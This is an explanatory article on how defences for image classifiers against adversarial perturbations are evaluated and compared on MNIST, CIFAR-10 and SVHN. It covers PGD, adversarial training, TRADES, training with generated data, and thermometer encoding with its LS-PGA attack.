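# Adversarial training combined with input transformations: how image-classifier defences are compared on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

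## What is measured when a defence is tested against adversarial images?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9 or "frog". An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label while a person still recognises the original content. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define it as an image x′ that is close to the original x under some chosen distance and that the classifier gives a label different from the true one.

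Some defences train the network on adversarial images (adversarial training). Others alter every incoming image before the network classifies it (an input transformation), and many proposals do both. To judge a defence, a tester attacks the defended classifier and measures the percentage of test images it still labels correctly. This percentage can vary by tens of points depending on how much the attacker may change each image, how much the attacker knows, and how thoroughly the attacker searches for a change that causes an error, so it means little unless the tester states all three.

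### Distance and budget

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. Researchers usually rescale them from the stored range of 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1. Write δ for the list of changes, x′ − x. Two measures of its size matter here:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

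The perturbation budget ε limits how much an attacker can change an image, measured by either the ℓ∞ norm or the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, an attacker may raise or lower every value by up to 0.03. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them.

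A real attacker has no reason to respect either cap. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such caps are "highly limited" as a model of real threats. They defend them because they are precise enough to test, and because a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### The three datasets

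MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, frogs, ships and trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour images of digits cropped from photographs of house fronts, often with parts of neighbouring digits at the edges.

| Dataset | Image size | Numbers per image | Test images | ℓ∞ budget in the 2018 comparisons |
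|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10,000 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10,000 | 0.031 (8/255) |
| SVHN | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 26,032 | 0.047 (12/255) |

Papers write the CIFAR-10 budget in different ways. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives it as 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, while Athalye and colleagues give 0.031, which they explain as 8/256. The difference is too small to matter.

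The MNIST budget is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 one because the images differ. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that MNIST images are close to pure black and white, with each pixel recording roughly "ink" or "no ink". People can often still read a digit under noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 photographs unrecognisable, according to Carlini and colleagues. MNIST is also unusually easy to defend with an input transformation. At a budget of 0.3, a background pixel can rise from 0 to 0.3 and an ink pixel can fall from 1 to 0.7, and rounding at 0.5 restores both. Rounding can't restore photographs this way because their pixel values span the whole range.

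### How many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the weakness with about the simplest classifier there is, a linear one. Suppose it has to separate 3s from 7s. It multiplies each of the n pixel values by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and answers "7" if the total is positive:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b$$

An attacker with a picture of a 7 wants to push this score down. The best move is to darken every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and brighten every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, and the whole change comes to

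$$s(x+\delta) = s(x) - \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

An MNIST image has n = 784 pixels. If the weights average 0.05 in absolute size, their absolute values sum to 39.2, and an attack with a budget of 0.1 per pixel can lower the score by 3.92. Suppose the original image scores 2. Logistic regression, the standard way of turning such a score into a probability, converts this to an 88% probability that the image is a 7. The altered image scores −1.92, which lowers the probability to 13%.

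Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is 0.14, which is 28 times smaller. That factor is the square root of the number of pixels, 784, so the gap widens as images get bigger. A classifier can therefore handle noisy images well and still be highly vulnerable to attack.

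The figure of 3.92 is an upper limit, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1 and a pixel that is already black can't be made darker. Even so, when Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% on images altered at ε = 0.25.

They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the premise that a network behaves linearly around a given picture, and its results make the argument doubtful. The original and altered pictures lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear along the line between them than in a random direction. The sum above is therefore exact for a linear classifier but only a rough guide for a deep network,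 although the attack derived from it still works.

### One step, then many

A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but it has a gradient. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss: a number that is large when a network with weights θ gives a low probability to the true label y of picture x. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens, and the attacker obtains it with the same backpropagation that trains the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

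$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For the linear classifier, this is the same as the best attack described above, apart from the limits on pixel values. At ε = 0.25, it caused one MNIST neural network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original picture over the whole distance ε, and on a curved loss surface that gradient soon goes out of date. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

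$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Π is the projection, which maps an image outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. Under ℓ∞, it clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to between 0 and 1. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker follows the rescaled gradient instead of its sign.

The tester chooses the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts, all of which affect the result. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01, a total of 0.4, which is enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the 0.3 budget but not from one edge to the other. On CIFAR-10 they trained against 7 steps of 2 (on the 0 to 255 scale) and tested with up to 20. If the steps are too short, the attack may not reach an adversarial image, and if they are too long, it repeatedly overshoots. Croce and Hein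 (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the outcome highly sensitive to step size. They also found that the loss tends to level off after a few steps, so a large number of steps is poor evidence of a strong attack. As a simple check, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds on more images.

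A restart means running the whole attack again from another random point inside the budget and keeping any success. Restarts are used because the loss surface has many separate peaks and a single run climbs only one of them. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the peaks were far apart but had very similar heights, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Restarts can still help, since a slightly higher peak may be enough to change the label.

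### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Testers report it alongside everything else because some defences gain robustness by getting worse at the ordinary task. Robust accuracy is the share still labelled correctly under a stated attack and budget. What one would like to know is the true value, over N test images xⱼ with labels yⱼ, where c(x) is the label that the classifier returns:

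$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[c(x_j+\delta) = y_j\big]$$

The bracket is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum runs over every permitted change δ, so an image contributes 0 if even one of these changes makes the classifier mislabel it. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack also contributes 0, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

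Computing that minimum exactly is usually impractical for networks of useful size. An attack tries only some of the permitted changes. If one of them causes an error, the image has definitely failed, but if none does, the tester counts the image as robust even though a better search might have found an error. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

The results of Mądry and colleagues show the size of this effect. Their adversarially trained MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 98.8%. At ε = 0.3 it scored 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, 90.4% against 40 steps with 20 restarts, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network, with a clean accuracy of 87.3%, scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. Each network's score fell from one attack to the next only because the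 search improved. If another group had tested a rival CIFAR-10 defence with FGSM alone and reported 55%, nobody could have told which defence was better.

When testers use several attacks, they get the tightest upper bound on robustness by counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Carlini and colleagues recommend this over reporting each attack's average separately. Proofs of robustness give a lower bound, but in 2020 Croce and Hein judged provable defences not yet competitive with adversarial training at large budgets on data such as CIFAR-10.

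Some claimed scores are clearly impossible. An attacker with a budget (ε) of 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than chance. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

### What the attacker knows

The threat model describes what the attacker wants, is allowed to do and knows. In most tests on these datasets, the attacker wants any wrong label (an untargeted attack) and may change the image by at most ε. The tests differ mainly in what the attacker knows.

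A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and exactly how the defence works. Keeping the method secret does not count as a defence. If the defence makes random choices while classifying, the attacker knows the distribution they come from but not the particular draws, under the convention that Athalye and colleagues follow. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret, much like a cryptographic key, but not a fixed random vector added to the network's outputs, because an attacker could work out the vector from those outputs.

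A black-box attacker cannot see the target model's weights. A transfer attacker computes adversarial images on a different network, called the source, and applies them to the target, and may know roughly what architecture or training data the target has. A query-based attacker sends images to the target and uses its outputs. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, divides query-based attacks into score-based ones, in which the attacker gets the model's confidence values, and decision-based ones, in which the attacker gets only the final label.

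Terms for what an attacker knows vary somewhat between sources. NIST uses "gray-box" for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights, and some authors reserve "no-box" for an attacker with neither knowledge of the model nor access to it. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box tests became the usual standard because they permit the strongest attacks and so measure a defence most accurately.

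A defence's measured accuracy depends on how much the attacker knows about the network. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 50.0% of images correctly against 7 steps of PGD on its own gradients. It classified 64.2% correctly when the adversarial images were transferred from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a network trained only on ordinary images.

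### Transformations in front of the network

An input transformation is a function g that runs before the classifier f, so the defended system computes f(g(x)). The budget applies to x, the image the attacker submits, no matter how much g changes it afterwards.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), covers many defences that transform the input, which fall into a few kinds. Discretisation replaces each pixel value with one of a small number of levels. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) tests one form of this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Filtering replaces each pixel with an average or median of its neighbourhood. Noise injection adds fresh random values to every pixel. Random resizing and padding changes the picture's scale and position by amounts the attacker cannot predict. Reconstruction discards some or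 all of the picture and rebuilds it. ME-Net deletes pixels at random and fills the gaps from those that remain, while Defense-GAN substitutes the nearest picture that an image-generating network can produce.

Several input transformations have no usable gradient, or have a different gradient on every run. FGSM and PGD depend on gradients, so they can fail against a defence that uses these transformations even when many adversarial images exist. This is called gradient masking, and when it happens, the measured robust accuracy is far higher than the true value.

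## Why is adversarial training the baseline?

Adversarial training is the baseline because anyone who adds an input transformation to it has to show that the combination does better than adversarial training alone. It changes a network's weights without adding anything in front of the network, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss and run PGD on the network directly. This makes a good result less likely to come from gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, the baseline's accuracy under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255 rose from about 47% in 2018 to above 70% by 2023.

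### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change each image first:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ that most raises the loss of a fixed network. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep the average loss low under that attack (𝔼 is the average over images and their labels).

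A network that brought this value close to zero would resist almost every permitted change, including those that no known attack would find. But training uses only the best change that PGD finds, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that other attacks do no better than PGD.

### One training step

On CIFAR-10, one step of the procedure goes as follows.

1. The program takes a small batch of training images and moves each one to a random point inside the budget.
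2. Holding the weights fixed, it runs seven steps of PGD on each image.
3. It computes the loss on the altered images, with their true labels, and takes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
4. It moves the weights a little way against this gradient and goes on to the next batch.

Restarts would add little during training, because each image gets a new random starting point in every epoch (a full pass through the training set).

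The gradient in step 3 treats the worst change δ as fixed, even though δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the gradient taken at the worst δ still gives a direction that lowers the inner maximum. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their standard components have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both problems and rely instead on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial images fell steadily.

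The attack used in training has to be strong. When the group trained with single-step FGSM at large budgets, the network overfitted to the narrow set of images FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large, because it must assign the same label throughout a box around each image instead of at a single point. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task well gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. For CIFAR-10, the group made its network ten times wider.

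### The original figures and the re-test

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 93.2% (PGD, 40 steps) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 50.0% (PGD, 7 steps) |

For comparison, the ordinary MNIST network fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone.

The designers made these measurements themselves, and they have an interest in attacks failing. Athalye and colleagues checked the results independently when they examined nine defences with claims of white-box robustness that were accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. They measured 47% accuracy under attack for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which is between the designers' results against 7 and 20 steps of PGD.

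The other five defences in the group with CIFAR-10 results scored between 0% and 15%. The comparison slightly favours adversarial training because two of the five were tested without the adversarial training their designers had proposed to combine with them. The 15% score came from a less computationally demanding variant of adversarial training, which used single-step attacks on its final network and was tested at about half the perturbation limit.

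Athalye and colleagues also looked for signs of masked gradients. If a one-step attack beats an iterative one, or a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the gradients are probably a poor guide for the attack. In their tests, iterative PGD lowered accuracy more than one-step FGSM, and white-box attacks lowered it more than black-box transfer attacks. This is good evidence that PGD was working properly against the network, though 47% is still only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

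### What it costs

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 95.2% to 87.3%, so the share of ordinary photographs the network mislabelled rose from 4.8% to 12.7%, more than two and a half times as many. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points.

The protection also depends on the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited robustness under other measures of distance. On MNIST, however, Mądry and colleagues found that their ℓ∞-trained network kept quite good accuracy under ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5, though they tested this only with PGD. The same network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the ℓ∞ budget passed the 0.3 used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten CIFAR-10 models from a leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks and tested them under ℓ1 and ℓ2 as well. It claims that testing under several norms reveals worst-case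 failures that would otherwise be missed.

Adversarial training is also slow. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so seven steps plus the weight update need eight of each, where ordinary training needs one. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) puts the CIFAR-10 procedure at about four days on a single Titan X graphics card. To shorten this, it proposes computing the gradients for the pixels and the weights in one backward pass, updating both at once, repeating each batch several times, and cutting the number of epochs to match.

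*Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that this "free" method still took over 10 hours on CIFAR-10, while ordinary training took minutes. Faster training may reduce robustness, since the model from *Fast is better than free* has the lowest robust accuracy of the ten in *Auto-ART*, 43.21%. The extra time is needed only during training. Once trained, the network classifies an image as quickly as an ordinary network of the same design.

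### TRADES: a separate term for robustness

The objective of Mądry and colleagues has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They split the robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get mislabelled, into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

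Boundary error is the share of images that the network labels correctly but that a permitted change can push across its decision boundary.

A toy example shows how the two parts can conflict. The line from 0 to 1 is divided into strips of width ε, labelled alternately 0 and 1. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker with budget ε can push any point into the next strip, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always outputs 1 is right half the time, and no attack can change its output. The example proves only that such a conflict can exist. Its true labels change within the attacker's budget, whereas researchers choose budgets for images that are small enough to leave the true label unchanged.

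Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here f_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs for x, and D measures how far apart two such lists are. Zhang and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss for D, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes it as the KL divergence, a closely related measure. The first term rewards the right label on the original image. The second penalises any change in the output when the image is altered within the budget, and doesn't use the true label.

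In the inner attack, PGD now searches for the image x′ whose output differs most from the output on x, whether or not the label changes. It can't start from x, where the difference and its gradient are both zero, so the program first adds a little random noise to x.

The weight β (written 1/λ in the original) sets the balance. With a small network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 20 steps) |
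|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On MNIST, at the easier budget of 0.1, clean accuracy barely moved over the same range, from 99.4% to 99.2%.

With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.61% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. The model of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.30% on clean images and 47.04% under the same attack. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES only to 56.43%. At β = 1, TRADES scored slightly higher than the older model in both clean accuracy (88.64%) and robust accuracy (49.14%). On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.3, the two had nearly the same robust accuracy (96.07% for TRADES and 96.01% for the older model).

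It is less clear how much of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from the new objective. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Rice and colleagues (2020) that got similar improvements from the older objective by stopping training early. Early stopping limits robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images begins to fall during training even though the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy holds steady. Some of the nine-point gap may therefore be due to one network being trained for too long.

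### More training images

Overfitting suggests a shortage of data, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Gowal and colleagues cite a model that scored 57.14% when trained on those images alone and 65.87% with extra real photographs. The extra photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection its owners later withdrew because it contained offensive pictures.

Gowal and colleagues generated the extra images instead, using an image generator trained on the original 50,000 images. They made a million new images and labelled them with a non-robust classifier trained on the same 50,000. They then ran adversarial training, with the TRADES objective, on batches that mixed original and generated images. Unlike the generator in Defense-GAN, this one is not used to classify test images.

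A generator trained only on the original images can still improve robustness. The proposed explanation is that the usual ways of enlarging a dataset, such as blending two pictures, give results too close to the originals, while generated pictures are more varied. Realism seems to matter less than one would expect, since even very blurry images, drawn from a simple statistical fit to each class, raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. The best generator tested was a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it in stages.

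Adding a million of these images raised one mid-sized network's robust accuracy from 54.44% (the average of ten runs) to 60.73%. With 100 million images and much longer training, the largest network reached 66.10%. A small network trained with 100 million images scored 58.50%, higher than the largest network trained without any. On SVHN, robust accuracy rose from 56.83% to 60.90%. These SVHN results use a budget of 8/255, so they are not comparable with the 2018 results, which use 12/255.

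In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced the generator with a newer diffusion model. They reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 93.25% clean accuracy, and 64.01% robust accuracy on SVHN, both at 8/255. Their results suggest that the new generator explains the smaller part of the gain. With the same network design, a million generated images and the same number of epochs, the closest earlier model had 63.74% on CIFAR-10 and theirs had 65.54%. The other five points came when they used 50 million images, doubled the batch size and trained for five times as many epochs. On SVHN, the new generator raised robust accuracy from 61.09% to 61.85%, and the rest of the gain came with more images and longer training.

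The clean accuracy of 93.25% is only about two points below what Mądry and colleagues got from ordinary training, though it came from a much larger network. Adversarial training can therefore recover much of the clean accuracy it lost in 2018, given enough images and computing time.

| CIFAR-10 model, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
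| Mądry and colleagues, re-tested in 2018 | none | 87.3% | 47% | PGD |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | none | 84.92% | 56.61% | PGD, 20 steps |
| Best without extra images, 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% | AutoAttack |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% | AutoAttack |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | AutoAttack |

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of attacks, is generally a harder test than PGD alone, so the actual rise is, if anything, larger than the table shows.

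Suppose a new defence scores 55% on CIFAR-10, 8 points above the 2018 baseline and almost 16 below the 2023 one. Interpreting either difference requires knowing how the defence was trained. The plain recipe still gives about the same robust accuracy as it always has. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% under AutoAttack for a small network trained with 10 PGD steps and no generated images. If the new defence started from that recipe, its 8 points may be a real gain, but if it used 50 million generated images, the added component has probably reduced its robustness.

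Current work mostly builds on one of these recipes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) inserts a new module into networks trained in three ways (the method of Mądry and colleagues, TRADES and a variant called MART), using the same 10-step attack for all three. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, treat diffusion-generated images with the TRADES loss as the state of the art. They add a term that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of the diffusion model, and report consistent improvements. Room for further gains may be limited, since *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites scaling work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too.

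## How was thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, and what did it report?

At ICLR 2018, Buckman and colleagues reported that adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. By comparison, the best network in the table above, from 2023, reaches 70.69%. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of 0s and 1s. PGD can't be applied directly to these discrete values, so the group designed a new attack, LS-PGA, and used it to train and test the networks.

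### The encoding

Divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal levels. The value 0.13 falls in the second level, 0.66 in the seventh and 0.92 in the tenth. Buckman and colleagues compare three ways of writing such values:

| Pixel value | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| One-hot code | 0100000000 | 0000001000 | 0000000001 |
| Thermometer code | 0111111111 | 0000001111 | 0000000001 |

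Quantising rounds a value to the middle of its level, and the result is still a single number. A one-hot code has a single 1, at the position of the level. A thermometer code has a 1 at that position and at every later one. If b(x) is the number of the level that x falls in, digit l of the thermometer code is

$$\tau(x)_l = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } l \ge b(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

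Brighter pixels therefore have fewer 1s. Athalye and colleagues swap the 0s and 1s, writing 0.66 as 1111110000, so brighter pixels have more 1s, which fits the name "thermometer" better. Both versions carry the same information.

Unlike one-hot codes, thermometer codes preserve information about how far apart two pixel values are. Any two different one-hot codes differ in exactly two digits, so 0.66 appears as far from 0.92 as from 0.13. The thermometer codes for 0.66 and 0.92 differ in three digits, and those for 0.66 and 0.13 differ in five. The researchers wanted to keep this information because neighbouring shades are more alike than distant ones.

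In either code, changing a pixel's value has no effect unless the value crosses into another level. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) uses this property to assess a different kind of network with thermometer inputs.

### Why it was expected to help

Thermometer encoding comes from the linear explanation of adversarial images, in which many small pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that some strongly nonlinear networks resist attack better but are hard to train and classify ordinary images less well. Goodfellow (2017) explained the difficulty in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, a talk on the new method. Training requires changes to the weights to have large, predictable effects on the output, while defence requires changes to the input to have small or unpredictable effects. His group therefore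 made only the input layer nonlinear and left the rest of the network easy to train.

The first layer of a plain network multiplies a pixel value x by a weight w, so the pixel contributes wx, and a change of ε always shifts the contribution by wε. With a ten-level thermometer code, the same pixel has ten weights, and its contribution is

$$h(x) = \sum_{l \ge b(x)} w_l$$

Each time the pixel brightens by one level, the sum loses one weight. The graph of h is therefore a staircase, and training can give each step any height, up or down. Quantising also produces a staircase, but its steps are all the same height and follow the straight line wx, so an attack that crosses several levels has about the same effect as it would without quantising.

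If an attacker raises a black background pixel on MNIST from 0 to 0.3, it moves from level 1 to level 3, and h loses w₁ and w₂. If training has set both to zero, the change has no effect, but the pixel can still affect the result when it is bright. A plain network can ignore the change only by setting w to zero, which means ignoring the pixel altogether. When Buckman and colleagues plotted what their adversarially trained MNIST network had learned, they likewise found that changing a pure black or pure white pixel by up to 0.3 had barely any effect on what entered the network.

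This mechanism is plausible for MNIST but less so for photographs, whose pixel values are too spread out for any set of flat stretches to protect most of them. The general argument also assumes that deep networks fail because they are too linear, which the 2019 measurements described earlier make doubtful.

### Why PGD can't pass through it

Backpropagation computes the gradient that PGD needs by multiplying the slopes of all the operations between each pixel and the loss. Thermometer encoding is a step function, so its slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The product is therefore zero for every pixel, whatever the rest of the network does, and PGD stays at its starting point.

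An attacker could instead take the gradient with respect to the digits of the code, since the network after the encoding is smooth enough. But a step along this gradient produces digits such as 0.3 or 1.2, which no pixel value's code contains. The attack therefore has to search only among valid codes that the budget allows.

The group had to solve this problem for training as well as testing, because they needed a working white-box attack to generate adversarial images to train on.

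### LS-PGA, step by step

Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA) lets each pixel be a blend of several levels during the attack, then assigns it a single level at the end.

1. It lists the levels that contain at least one value within ε of the original.
2. It gives each of these levels a random score u, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All other levels get a score of minus infinity, which rules them out for the whole attack.
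3. It converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1, using the formula below.
4. It blends the thermometer codes of the levels in those proportions and runs the network on the blended image.
5. It computes the loss, finds by backpropagation how the loss depends on each score, and moves the scores in the direction that raises the loss.
6. It lowers the temperature T, which makes the blend more one-sided, and returns to step 3.
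7. After the last round, it picks the level with the highest score and gives the network that level's exact code.

The proportion p of level l, and the update in step 5 with step size ξ, are

$$p_l = \frac{e^{u_l/T}}{\sum_m e^{u_m/T}} \qquad\qquad u_l \leftarrow u_l + \xi \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_l}$$

Every operation from the scores to the loss now has a usable slope, which restores the gradient that the encoding blocked. The scores that this formula converts into proportions are usually called logits.

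With ten levels and a budget of 0.1, an attacker can change a pixel value of 0.66 to anything from 0.56 to 0.76, a range that falls in levels 6, 7 and 8. If all three levels have a score of 0, each makes up one third of the blend, and the blended code is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, 1, 1. If the attack then raises the score of level 8 to 2, that level makes up 79% of the blend at T = 1. At T = 0.28, it makes up more than 99%, so the blend is almost a real code. Without this sharpening, the attack might find a blend that fools the network but no longer does so once a single level is chosen for the pixel.

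Buckman and colleagues describe the temperature as decaying at a rate of 1.2 per step, but their printed formula multiplies T by 1.2, which would raise it. They presumably meant division. Dividing by 1.2 seven times gives the 0.28 in the example.

The group also designed a simpler attack, Discrete Gradient Ascent (DGA), which keeps each pixel at a single level instead of blending several. It starts each pixel at a random permitted level, uses the gradient with respect to the code to estimate how much each permitted level would raise the network's loss, and moves the pixel to the level with the highest estimate. DGA and LS-PGA are equivalent when run for a single step. With more steps, LS-PGA was stronger in every case they tried, so they used it for all the results on encoded networks.

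Training then follows the procedure of Mądry and colleagues with LS-PGA in place of PGD.

### Set-up

The group used 16 levels unless it stated otherwise, so each level is 0.0625 wide.

| Dataset | Network | Budget ε | Attack steps | Levels within reach | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional network | 0.3 | 40 | 5, for a pure black or white pixel | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, depth 30, width factor 4 | 0.031 | 7 | at most 2 | 0.08% |
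| SVHN | Wide ResNet, depth 15, width factor 4 | 0.047 | 10 | at most 3 | 2.3% |

The attacker's budget and the width of a level determine which levels the attacker can reach. On CIFAR-10, an attacker can usually only leave a colour value in its level or push it into one neighbouring level.

The extra parameters are all in the first layer, which needs 16 weights for every one it needed before. Buckman and colleagues argue that this increase is too small to explain the gains in robustness. Their argument is reasonable, given that Mądry and colleagues had to widen their network tenfold.

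Training and testing used the same number of steps, with one random restart. The plain baseline is the group's replication of adversarial training, trained and tested with PGD. Its CIFAR-10 network is narrower than the one Mądry and colleagues used, with a width factor of 4 instead of 10, which may be why it scored 41.78% rather than the 50.0% they published.

### White-box results

All the networks in this table had adversarial training, using only attacked images. In the transfer columns, the attacker computes the images on a plain network with either ordinary or adversarial training.

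| Dataset | Target | Clean | White-box | Transfer, ordinary source | Transfer, adversarially trained source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Baseline | 98.67% | 93.30% | 97.62% | 95.43% |
| MNIST | Thermometer | 99.03% | 94.02% | 98.07% | 97.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 87.67% | 41.78% | 85.60% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Thermometer | 89.88% | 79.16% | 88.25% | 67.96% |
| SVHN | Baseline | 94.79% | 59.63% | 81.24% | 46.77% |
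| SVHN | Thermometer | 97.74% | 94.77% | 84.97% | 48.67% |

Under white-box attack on SVHN, the encoded network scored as well as the baseline did on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under white-box attack was 37 points higher than that of the group's own baseline and 29 points higher than the published figure, which is the comparison in the abstract. Athalye and colleagues later reproduced the CIFAR-10 result against LS-PGA but cut accuracy to 30% with their own attack.

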